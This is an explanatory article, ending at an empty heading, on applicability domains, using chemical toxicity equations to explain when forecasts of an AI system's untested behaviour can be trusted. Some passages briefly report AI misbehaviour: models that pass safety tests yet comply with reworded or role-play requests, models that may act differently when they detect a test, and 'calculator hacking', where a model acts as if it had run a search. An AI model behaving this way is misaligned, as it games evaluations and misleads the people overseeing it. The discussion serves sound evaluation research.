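# Applicability domains and internal structure: when predictions of an AI system's untested behaviour can be trusted

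## Two kinds of prediction and what an applicability domain is

The applicability domain of a predictor is the set of inputs on which its stated accuracy can be expected to hold. A predictor is anything that makes a prediction, such as an equation, a statistical model, a confidence score or a human argument. Chemists developed the idea for equations that estimate how poisonous a substance is from its structure. It matters for artificial intelligence because nobody can test an AI system on every input it will receive. Any claim about its behaviour on untested inputs rests on evidence from tested ones, and that evidence may not carry over.

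A simple equation for the toxicity of chemicals to fish shows how badly the carrying-over can go. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Toxicities to Vibrio fischeri and Fish*, fitted it to 121 unreactive chemicals, such as alkanes, alcohols, ethers and ketones. Its one input is log Kow, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more readily a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. Its output is the LC50, the concentration (in moles per litre) that kills half the fish within 96 hours:

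log(1/LC50) = 0.883 × log Kow + 1.16

The equation fits very well, accounting for 94% of the variation among the 121 chemicals. Its standard error is 0.32 on the log scale, so a typical prediction is off by a factor of about two.

The equation greatly underestimates the toxicity of acrolein, a small, reactive aldehyde. ANZECC & ARMCANZ's *Acrolein in freshwater and marine water* (2000), part of the Australian and New Zealand water guidelines, says it is used to kill waterweed in irrigation canals. Published values of its log Kow range from about 0 to 0.9, for which the equation predicts an LC50 between 0.6 and 4 grams per litre. That would make acrolein nearly harmless. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Tier II Acute and Chronic Aquatic Life Values* (2015) gives a measured average of 15.13 micrograms per litre for the fathead minnow, one of the four fish species used to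 derive the equation, so the prediction is wrong by a factor of at least 40,000.

The input does not show that the prediction will be wrong, because small alcohols and ketones, which belong to the family behind the equation, also have log Kow values close to zero. The chemicals differ in how they poison fish. Unreactive chemicals disturb cell membranes, an effect that toxicologists call baseline toxicity, and log Kow is a good measure of how much of the substance gets into the fish. Reactive chemicals can also bond permanently with proteins. Wang and colleagues counted the chemicals in each class that were more than ten times as toxic to fish as the equation predicts. They found 1 among 122 in the unreactive family, compared with 7 out of 8 simple aldehydes and 16 out of 22 α,β-unsaturated esters, which carry a reactive double bond.

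The edge can also run through a single chemical family. In *Uptake and Biotransformation Govern the Toxicity of Reactive Acrylamides*, Grasse, Scholz and colleagues (2026) compared a similar baseline equation with tests of ten closely related chemicals on zebrafish embryos. Six were 17 to 86 times more toxic than the equation predicts, while the other four stayed within the usual tolerance of a factor of ten. The team then added a second descriptor (a measured feature that represents an input), which was how fast each chemical reacts with glutathione, a molecule cells use to defend themselves. This raised the explained share of the variation from 73% to 87%. Grasse and colleagues treat these correlations as only indicative because they tested just ten chemicals.

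### The OECD's five principles

Chemists call such equations QSARs, short for quantitative structure–activity relationships. In 2004 a European workshop took up the applicability domain as a subject of its own. In November of the same year the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, agreed on what a QSAR needs before a regulator considers it. According to the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), the model should come with:

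1. a defined endpoint, so that everyone knows which effect the model predicts and under which test conditions;
2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can reproduce the predictions;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. measures of how well the model fits the data behind it, how robust it is, and how well it predicts new data;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The practical stakes rose in 2007, when the European chemicals law REACH came into force. As Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) point out in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, the law allows QSAR predictions where measurements are lacking, as long as someone can justify the model's validity.

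The third and fifth principles already pair the two questions that come up whenever someone predicts an AI system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, namely how far the new case lies from the known ones and whether anyone understands why the predictions are right. The OECD did not separate these questions very strictly, since its note on the third principle lists mechanisms of action among the limits of a domain, alongside chemical structures and physical properties. Its note on the fifth allows that a model without a known mechanism may still be useful, so long as its developers have considered how the descriptors might be connected with the effect and have documented the connection.

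For the fish equation a mechanistic interpretation exists, and it is short. The lethal concentration in the water equals the lethal concentration inside the fish (the critical body residue, CBR) divided by the factor by which fish concentrate the substance (the bioconcentration factor, BCF). In logarithms:

log(1/LC50) = log(1/CBR) + log BCF

For unreactive chemicals the first term is nearly constant, because they all kill at about 2 to 8 millimoles per kilogram of fish. The second term rises linearly with log Kow, so the sum of the two does too. This account explains the linear shape of the relation better than its slope, since the bioconcentration formula that Wang and colleagues cite has a slope of 0.66, while their fitted equation has a slope of 0.883.

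Still, the mechanism behind the equation defines its domain by showing where it should fail. Reactive chemicals kill at much lower internal concentrations, so the first term is no longer constant. Chemicals with a log Kow above about 7 stick to particles in the water and enter the fish too slowly for a 96-hour test, so the second term no longer follows its line. It is harder to establish whether the mechanism can also justify predictions beyond the tested cases.

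The OECD's later *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes the applicability domain as the region of chemical structures and responses in which a model predicts "with a given reliability". A domain therefore depends on the accuracy required. Someone who can accept a tenfold error may use the fish equation more widely than someone who needs a twofold one. The framework also notes that developers can generally improve a model's performance by narrowing its domain.

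Regulators had found that a valid model can still give unacceptable predictions, so the framework adds four principles for judging a single prediction: the input must be correct, the substance must lie inside the domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must fit the regulatory purpose. Assessors should normally set aside a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain. If the substance is near the border, they have to look at other evidence of reliability, such as how well the model predicted similar substances.

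One of the OECD's illustrations fits acrolein closely. A developer defines a domain by ranges of physical properties and adds that the model is meant only for certain chemical classes. A substance from another class is then outside the domain, even if all its properties fall within the ranges. A substance may also be formally outside only because nobody had measured anything like it when the developer built the model. If new measurements on similar substances agree with the model, the prediction becomes more reliable. The developer's boundary is a proxy for whether a prediction will be accurate, so it can include substances the model predicts badly and exclude ones it predicts well.

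### The predictor and the system

Someone can also make predictions about the fish equation itself. Suppose a regulator uses the class-by-class counts of Wang and colleagues to forecast whether the equation will underestimate a new chemical's toxicity more than tenfold. The equation was trained on the 121 unreactive chemicals, which do not include unsaturated esters. But the counts include 22 unsaturated esters with known outcomes, so the regulator can forecast that the equation will probably fail in this way on a new one, with a chance of roughly 16 in 22. The counts contain no fish tests of thioureas, so the regulator has no record from which to forecast the equation's error on them.

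The same two roles exist with AI, and the literature uses the same vocabulary for both. An AI model may predict something about the world, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, based on a chest X-ray. Suppose the developers of such a model trained it only on adults from one hospital. Those X-rays and their diagnoses are the data that matter for its domain. A child's X-ray is a doubtful case because the training set had no children in it.

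The AI model may instead be the system that the prediction is about, with something else as the predictor. Suppose a company wants to know how often a language model will apply the refund policy correctly when customers write in Welsh. An analyst builds a forecast from 2,000 scored test conversations, all in English. The data that matter are now those 2,000 conversations. The language model may have read a great deal of Welsh in training and may do very well, but the analyst has no scored Welsh cases and so no basis for stating its accuracy in Welsh. Now suppose the model has read hardly any Welsh, but the test record contains 500 Welsh conversations, of which it handled half correctly. Welsh is then unfamiliar to the system, but the predictor has relevant data, so "about half" is a well-founded forecast for more conversations of the same sort.

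The predictor and the system are easy to confuse when both are part of the same model. If a language model gives an answer with a confidence estimate, the estimate is the predictor and the model that answers is the system. Even if the model's answers on a new topic are good, its confidence estimates may not be accurate.

### Statistical terms

Interpolation means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. If fish tests cover chemicals with log Kow values of 1, 2, 4 and 5, an estimate at 3 is an interpolation and an estimate at 8 is an extrapolation. Sahigara and colleagues count predictions inside the applicability domain as interpolations and those outside it as extrapolations. The classification depends on which descriptors are used. Acrolein, for example, lies between the known points in log Kow but far beyond them in reactivity. When there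 are many descriptors, methods for measuring distance are needed to define what counts as "between".

Extrapolation along a single descriptor can also fail. *An Integrated Approach Combining Regulatory Tests in tg(cyp19a1b:GFP) Zebrafish Embryos*, a study of bisphenols, used a baseline equation that applies only up to a stated level of fat solubility, so it treated the most fat-soluble bisphenols separately. The predictions for seven of the ten chemicals came within a factor of four, but tetrachlorobisphenol A was about thirty times less toxic than predicted.

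An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the data used to build or check the predictor, and out-of-distribution if it does not. If a chemist sets aside every tenth chemical of a randomly ordered collection for testing, the test is in-distribution. Chemicals from a pesticide catalogue would be out-of-distribution for a predictor built on industrial solvents. Being in-distribution is not the same as being inside the applicability domain, because a predictor can get an unusual input from the same source badly wrong and can work well on inputs from a new source.

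A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of the test and those of use. In one form, the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as when a laboratory that used to receive mostly alcohols begins to receive mostly ethers. In the other, the relation itself changes, as when the same chemicals are tested on *Vibrio fischeri*, a luminous bacterium, instead of fish. Wang and colleagues found that 7 of the 16 amines tested on both were more than ten times as toxic to the bacterium. Updating a language model can cause the same kind of shift for anyone forecasting its answers, because the same questions may now get different answers. Detecting this second kind of shift requires new outcomes, because comparing old and new inputs cannot reveal it.

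Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor gives a language model an 80% chance of success on each of 100 questions, and the model gets about 80 of them right, the predictor is calibrated on those questions. But it gave every question the same score, so it did not separate easy questions from hard ones. Researchers often measure that ability with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, if two questions the model answered correctly had scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two it got wrong had 0.7 and 0.2, then three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving every score would change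 the calibration but not the AUROC, so the two have to be measured separately. Both describe only the cases on which they were measured, and either can get worse when the distribution of cases shifts.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the network is in use. In this sense the fish equation has two weights, 0.883 and 1.16, while a large language model has billions. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from each input to its output. For example, a single unit might receive the numbers 2 and 3, multiply them by weights of 0.5 and 1, and add the results to get an activation of 4. With the next input, the weights will be the same but the activation will probably be different.

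Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have layers containing attention heads. For each token, an attention head computes how much to draw on each earlier token and moves information accordingly. In "Anna phoned Tom because he was late", a head might move information from "Tom" to the position of "he".

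The mechanism of a behaviour is the set of internal parts, and their interactions, that produces it. Interpreting a language model in the sense of the OECD's fifth principle would require identifying those parts among billions of weights, none of which comes with a physical meaning such as how much of a chemical a fish absorbs.

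## Stating the prediction and the assumptions behind it

A prediction about an AI system is useful only if some observation could prove it wrong. "The assistant is safe for medical questions" does not meet this standard. If a user reports a dangerous reply, the developer can answer that the question was not medical, that the advice was harmless in context, or that a newer version has replaced the one at fault.

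Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish constructs, which are abstract qualities such as trustworthiness, from criteria, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. "Safe" is a construct. The wider the gap between what evaluators measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence has to be, so it helps to replace the construct with a criterion and then fill in the details:

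1. Name the behaviour. "Safe" becomes "does not give dosing advice that could put the user in hospital".
2. Name the system, with everything that affects its replies: version 4.2 of the model, its current instructions, and web search switched on.
3. Say which inputs count and over what period: conversations from November to April in which an adult asks in English about over-the-counter painkillers.
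4. Give a probability: fewer than 1 in 200 of these conversations will contain such advice.
5. Say who decides: two pharmacists working separately from a written guide, with a third to settle disagreements.

The claim no longer covers children, prescription drugs or next summer's version, so any claim about those needs other evidence.

The prediction also needs a rule for interpreting the result. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends fixing in advance which results would support a claim, defeat it or leave it unresolved. Suppose the pharmacists read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations, each from a different user. At 95% confidence, four or fewer dangerous conversations would support the prediction and sixteen or more would defeat it. Anything from five to fifteen would leave it unresolved, even though 5 in 2,000 is only half the predicted limit.

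The unit of counting also matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report that its early model Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that are harmful, which cannot be calculated because the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

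### Three conditions for getting from test to use

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Kaur lists three things that any inference from such a test to real use requires:

1. statistical sufficiency: enough cases to tell a real difference from chance;
2. distributional validity: test inputs that represent the inputs in use;
3. structural generalization: robustness beyond the particular items in the test.

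A clean result from too few cases means little. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model that misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 such requests has a 59% chance of passing them all.

Even a very large test can mislead if its inputs don't represent real use. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice only about children's doses, and the test contains no such questions. The assistant could get a perfect score and still have any rate of harm in use, because that rate depends on how many parents ask about doses. Some assumption has to link the test inputs to the real ones. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chat queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble requests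 from actual attackers.

Structural generalization fails when a model has learned to pass the test. Such a model may refuse a request in the familiar wording but comply when the same request is in the past tense, in another language or part of a role-play. This can happen even if the test questions were a fair sample of real ones, for instance because the developer later trained the model on them. Kaur therefore wants developers to report results on rewordings and on kinds of attack that they kept out of training.

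### Goodman's problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that observations alone do not determine what to expect next. Suppose every emerald examined before some future date is green. The hypothesis that all emeralds are green fits these observations, but the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue" fits them equally well. A thing is grue if it is examined before that date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Under the first hypothesis, the next emerald examined after that date will be green, and under the second it will be blue.

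The fish equation is a less artificial example. Its 121 chemicals fit both "toxicity rises with log Kow" and "toxicity rises with log Kow in unreactive chemicals". Only the first rule covers acrolein, which is reactive. Likewise, 2,000 good answers about painkillers may show that the assistant handles doses well, or only that it does so when the user spells the drug's name correctly and mentions no other medicine.

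Collecting more data of the same kind does not help when two explanations involving hidden causes imply the same observations. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that even perfect knowledge of those observations would not show which explanation is right. A thousand reported cases of a disease could mean 2,000 infections of which doctors detect half, or 10,000 of which they detect a tenth. To decide between these, someone has to measure something else, such as antibodies in a random sample of people, or justify an assumption about detection.

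Goodman answered that people may project predicates that have been projected successfully before, as "green" has and "grue" has not. Reynolds recommends a more practical approach, in which evaluators say which features they expect to carry over, then support that expectation by sampling the target cases directly, varying the features that might matter, drawing on background knowledge, or repeating the test with new systems, sites or periods. For the painkiller claim, evaluators could misspell the drug names and add a second medicine to some of the questions.

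### Sound steps that do not form a chain

Claims about AI in the workplace usually involve several steps. A developer reports a benchmark score, and someone reads it as a sign of a capability. Someone else expects the capability to carry over to a new task, and an employer assumes that staff will catch the remaining errors. Reynolds argues that the conclusion can be unsound even when each step is sound. He proposes comparing each step's conclusion with the next step's starting point in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

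Sometimes the findings behind a prediction are all true but don't cover every step it depends on. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that looks up its own sources. If the application also misses a decisive precedent in 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos will be defective for that reason. Both findings remain true, but neither study measured omissions.

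Steps can also meet and still give the wrong answer. Suppose one study relates benchmark scores to defects in drafts, and another measures how many defects survive review, using the same systems and requests. The correct way to combine them is:

P(final defect | score) = Σ P(final defect | draft, score) × P(draft | score)

The sum runs over the possible states of the draft, such as sound or defective. The review study supplies only P(final defect | draft), which is enough if the score gives no further information about the outcome of review once the state of the draft is known. This assumption can fail when systems make different kinds of errors. Suppose a high-scoring system produces 20 defective drafts and a low-scoring one produces 80, and reviewers catch 90 of the 100 defects. Applying that 90% rate to both systems predicts that 2 and 8 defective memos will remain. But if the low-scoring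 system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, and the high-scoring one mostly omits precedents, reviewers might catch 79 of the 80 and only 11 of the 20. The high-scoring system would then end up with 9 defective memos and the low-scoring one with 1.

Reynolds accepts that splitting "defective draft" into narrower categories would repair the inference. But someone has to know enough about legal errors to split it, and the original study has to have recorded the difference.

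Vendors of legal research tools made a similar unsupported inference when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the products draw on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds's main example is an imaginary employment-law group in Ontario that wants an AI application to draft memos for lawyers to review. The group will accept a defect rate of up to 3% after review and no citation that leads nowhere. It tests two kinds of request separately, each with and without irrelevant cases slipped into the search results. Reynolds made up these results to show how the verdicts work:

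| Request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | supported |
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | defeated |
| How much notice is reasonable? | irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | defeated |

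The second row is unresolved because 2 defects in 200 are compatible with a true rate of 3.11%, which is just above the limit. Success with termination clauses does not carry over to notice periods, even though both are "employment law".

These verdicts don't use the developer's benchmark score. The group tested a single application with a single score, so its data cannot show whether scores predict defects. The group replaced the chain of inference from the benchmark with its own test, which is often better but takes a lot of work. Two lawyers list the correct authorities for each of 400 requests before seeing any draft, and others then review and score the memos. Reynolds calls the design deliberately demanding and allows lighter evidence for narrower claims.

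### Declaring assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and that outside experts review them. The paper concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, in which evaluators give a model a simpler stand-in for a dangerous task and treat failure as a sign of safety. This works only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the stand-in, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

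For the painkiller claim, the listed assumptions might be that pharmacists can recognise dangerous advice from the text alone, that this winter's questions will resemble the sampled ones, and that the assistant behaves the same whether or not it detects a test. With this list, critics know what to check. The assumptions may still be false, and publishing some of them could alert malicious people to new methods.

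The biggest drawback of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is that it would halt the development of high-risk systems whose assumptions lack adequate justification. They think several of these assumptions cannot be justified at present, especially for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. Taken literally, the rule could stop a project even if testing had found nothing wrong. Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on how likely and how severe one thinks the harm would be. Mukundan and colleagues propose a more graduated response for systems that make consequential claims about people. If the evidence does not support a claim, they would have the institution narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected.

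### Scoring predictions made in advance

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes testing the people who make the predictions. In his main example, a developer submits a model and its initial test results to a regulator. The regulator builds new tests and describes them to the developer, who may not run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each new task, and the regulator runs the tests and scores the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, it probably does not understand how its test results generalise, and the regulator might ask for more testing or block the release.

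A good score is harder to interpret. If a model succeeds at 95% of the tasks, a developer who always answers "yes" will be right 95% of the time. General knowledge of AI models can also produce a respectable score. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to predict which situations in nine evaluations would make a given model misbehave or fail. The model's own description of what it would do had an average correlation of 0.04 with its actual behaviour, while the average behaviour of other models reached 0.53. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

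OpenAI has tried something close to this on its own product. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They took real conversations with an earlier model, let the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They registered forecasts before the release in March 2026 and revised them in April, before looking at the real outcomes. For K bad replies among N, a forecast rate p received this penalty:

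−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

The penalty is lowest on average for a forecaster who states the true rate, so there is nothing to gain from shading the numbers.

The main registered hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat the assumption that each rate stays as it was for the previous model. The results did not support this: the forecasts did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, though they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A second hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat estimates from deliberately difficult prompts. The April forecasts clearly did, but after seeing the outcomes the team found an error in how it had computed the rival estimates. Correcting it improved those estimates and reduced the forecasts' advantage. Because the correction came late, Williams and colleagues do not count the hypothesis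 as confirmed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Without registered predictions, it would have been easy to describe the method as broadly successful.

Scored predictions take time and supervision, and developers can game them by secretly running the tests first, or by exaggerating the dangers if the regulator punishes only underestimates. Committing before the model exists is one way to rule out secret testing. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its full test protocol in March 2026 and then applied it to six models released later. It is also unclear how precise such forecasts can be. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that language models had trouble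 predicting exact benchmark scores from descriptions but gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder. Chan admits that a developer might learn as much by running more tests.

### When nobody knows the future inputs

A forecaster has to know which conditions the system will meet and how it will behave in them. Chan separates these two questions, and his proposal tests only the second. For open-ended conversation, the conditions may be unknowable. People can type anything, and what they type changes with the news, the season and the tools connected to the model. A better assistant may attract harder questions, and attackers choose their words after seeing how the system responds. Future conversations are therefore not a random draw from a fixed pool, and a figure such as "1 in 200" has no clear meaning beyond the period and users it came from.

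Mathematical guarantees also depend on assumptions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives certified error limits for models that grade other models' output. These limits can cover hostile prompts, but they hold only while the mix of prompts stays the same. If the mix changes, someone has to label a new sample and recompute the limits.

In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, changes in the conversations caused less error than flaws in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Even forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private ones. But the models were successive versions of the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting similar results after a sudden change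 in what a model can do.

A forecaster can state a separate rate for each kind of question, so that readers can recalculate the overall rate without new tests when the mix of questions changes. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of conversations about adults' doses and 4% of conversations about children's doses. If 5% of conversations are about children's doses and the rest are about adults', the overall rate is 0.39%. If the children's share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 0.96%. This calculation assumes that the rate for each kind of question stays the same, and it can't be used for kinds of question that nobody has tested.

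## Measuring distance from the training data and drawing the boundary

Most methods for drawing the boundary of an applicability domain begin by measuring how far a new input lies from the predictor's training data. For the fish equation, those data are the 121 unreactive chemicals, and for a forecast about an AI assistant they are the scored test conversations. Each input is represented as a point in a space with one axis per descriptor, and a formula calculates the distance from the positions of the points. The same input can fall inside the domain under one formula and outside it under another.

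### Ranges and hulls

The simplest check uses the lowest and highest training value of each descriptor. An input passes if all its values lie within these ranges, so the accepted region is a rectangle with two descriptors and a box with more. The corners of this region may contain no training data. If a training set of adults covers heights from 150 to 200 centimetres and weights from 45 to 120 kilograms, someone who is 152 centimetres tall and weighs 118 kilograms passes, even if nobody in the data has a similar combination of height and weight. As a partial remedy, Sahigara and colleagues describe rotating the axes to follow the main directions of variation in the data (principal component analysis) and taking the ranges along the new axes. This addresses the corners, but gaps in the middle of the data still count as covered.

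The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. A point x lies inside if it is a weighted average of training points:

x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the example of a medical training set in which patients are 25 to 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is within the range of every descriptor but outside the convex hull of the training data.

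Listing the faces of a hull quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 points in ten dimensions can produce up to about 8 trillion of them. Checking whether a single input is inside the hull is much easier. A computer can search for the point of the hull closest to the input, and if the distance between them is zero, the input is inside. Otherwise, the difference between the two points shows which descriptors put the input outside and by how much. Yousefzadeh and Cao want AI models to report this to the people affected.

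The hull can still include large regions with no training data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Domain of Machine Learning Models using Kernel Density Estimates*, give the example of training points arranged in a circle, where the hull includes the empty middle. A single outlying training point can also stretch the hull a long way.

### Distance from the centre

Other methods measure how far an input lies from the average of the training data. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance treats all directions alike, which is a mistake when descriptors rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this with the covariance matrix S, a table of how much each descriptor varies and how strongly each pair varies together:

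D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average training point. Suppose two descriptors each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the centre. But their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because (2, 2) follows the trend and (2, −2) goes against it. The drawback is that the method requires estimating many quantities, 15 for five descriptors and about half a million for a thousand. If there are no more training points than descriptors, S has no inverse and the distance can't be calculated.

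Leverage is a closely related measure for regression equations. Put the training descriptors into a matrix X, with one row per training point and a column of ones for the intercept, and put a 1 in front of the new input x as well. With n training points, the leverage is:

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x = 1/n + D²/(n − 1)

If the relation is linear and the measurement errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the fitted value at x is the leverage h times the variance of a single error. The average leverage of the training points is p/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of training points. The usual warning limit is three times the average, or 3p/n.

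A small example shows what can go wrong. Take ten training points with one descriptor, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and at 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. Their mean is 10.5 and their squared deviations from it add up to 582.5, so:

h(x) = 0.1 + (x − 10.5)²/582.5

At 10.5 the leverage is 0.1, the lowest possible value. The training points have higher leverages, from 0.15 at 5 and 16 to 0.25 at 1 and 20. A straight line has two parameters, so the warning limit is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6, and the leverage at 10.5 is well below it. But the nearest training point is 5.5 away, while neighbours within each group are only 1 apart.

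This result makes sense if the relation is a straight line, because the groups of points on either side determine the line's height in the middle precisely. Suppose instead that the outcome is 0 in both groups and rises to 50 between them. The fitted line is then flat, matches all ten points exactly, and is off by 50 in the middle. Leverage at 10.5 is 0.1 in both cases, because it depends only on the descriptors.

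### Neighbours and density

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a new input to the closest training point, rather than to the centre. It shows that 10.5 lies in a gap, because the closest training point is 5.5 away, whereas every training point is 1 away from its nearest neighbour. The computer has to store the training data and compare each new input with it, which takes more computation than checking ranges but is usually feasible.

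A single stray training point can make the whole region around it look familiar. Averaging the distances to the five nearest training points, as Sahigara and colleagues do, reduces this problem but can make a gap in the data harder to detect. Each group in the example has only five points, so the fifth-nearest neighbour of every point lies in the other group. The average distance is therefore 5 at the training points 1 and 20, not much less than the 6.3 at 10.5, in the middle of the gap.

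Kernel density estimation places a small bump, called a kernel, on every training point and adds the bumps up. The result is high where there are many training points and low where there are few. With one descriptor and a bump of half-width b (the bandwidth), the density is:

f(x) = (1/nb) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/b)

Schultz and colleagues use a bump with the shape K(u) = ¾(1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. They then convert the density into a dissimilarity:

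d = 1 − f(x) / (highest density at any training point)

A value of 0 means the input lies where the training data are densest, and 1 means no training point is within range. The table shows these measures for the ten points, with a bandwidth of 2.

| Input | Within the range 1–20 | Leverage (limit 0.6) | Distance to nearest other training point | Dissimilarity d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 |
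| 3 | yes | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | yes | 0.13 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10.5 | yes | 0.10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 25 | no | 0.46 | 5 | 1 |
| 30 | no | 0.75 | 10 | 1 |

The input 25 passes the leverage test even though it lies outside the range of the data. Density identifies the gap and the outer edges, but with this kernel it gives 10.5 and 30 the same score. The density estimate also depends heavily on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 12, the bumps from the two groups overlap in the middle, and the estimated density at 10.5 is 20% higher than at any training point.

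### How the measures compare on real chemicals

Sahigara and colleagues compared these approaches on two models that predict a chemical's bioconcentration factor in fish. Both were small neural networks with five descriptors, trained on 378 chemicals. One test set had 95 chemicals set aside at random from the same collection. The other had 108 chemicals from a separate source, EPI Suite, after the team removed 49 that overlapped with the training data.

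For each method, the team counted the test chemicals outside the boundary and calculated how much larger the typical error was outside than inside. A negative number means that the model predicted the rejected chemicals better than the accepted ones. These are the results for one of the two models, with errors in logarithmic units:

| Method | Rejected, same source (of 95) | Extra error outside | Rejected, EPI Suite (of 108) | Extra error outside |
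|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0 | – | 2 | 1.80 |
| Ranges on rotated axes | 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 1.53 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Euclidean distance from centre | 7 | 0.15 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance from centre | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 7 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Kernel density | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

The nearest-neighbour row uses city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences in the descriptors. On chemicals from the same source, hardly any method separated good predictions from bad ones. The boundaries were much more useful on the EPI Suite chemicals. Without a boundary, the model's Q² (where 1 is perfect) was 0.62 on that set. It rose to 0.74 when the nearest-neighbour method rejected 11 chemicals, and only slightly higher, to 0.77, when kernel density rejected 46, almost half of the set.

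The ranking doesn't hold for the other model, where nearest neighbours raised Q² on the EPI Suite chemicals only from 0.63 to 0.66, while density raised it to 0.81. Part of the first model's improvement also came from three chemicals whose bioconcentration it badly underestimated and which several methods happened to reject. With so few large errors, rejecting one by chance can change the ranking.

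The cutoff mattered as much as the formula. With Euclidean distance from the centre, a cutoff of three times the average training distance rejected 1 of the 108 EPI Suite chemicals, while a cutoff of that average plus half a standard deviation rejected 36. Sahigara and colleagues chose the 95th percentile of the training distances because it improved the results while rejecting a reasonable number of chemicals. But they made this choice after seeing the test results, so those results are not an independent check of it. They conclude that no method suits every case and recommend trying all of them.

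*Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) presents a software library that gives chemists 11 ways to estimate an applicability domain, including all the kinds described above. The library also offers more than 30 ways to turn a molecule into a list of numbers, and that choice too affects which molecules count as neighbours.

### Choosing the cutoff from errors

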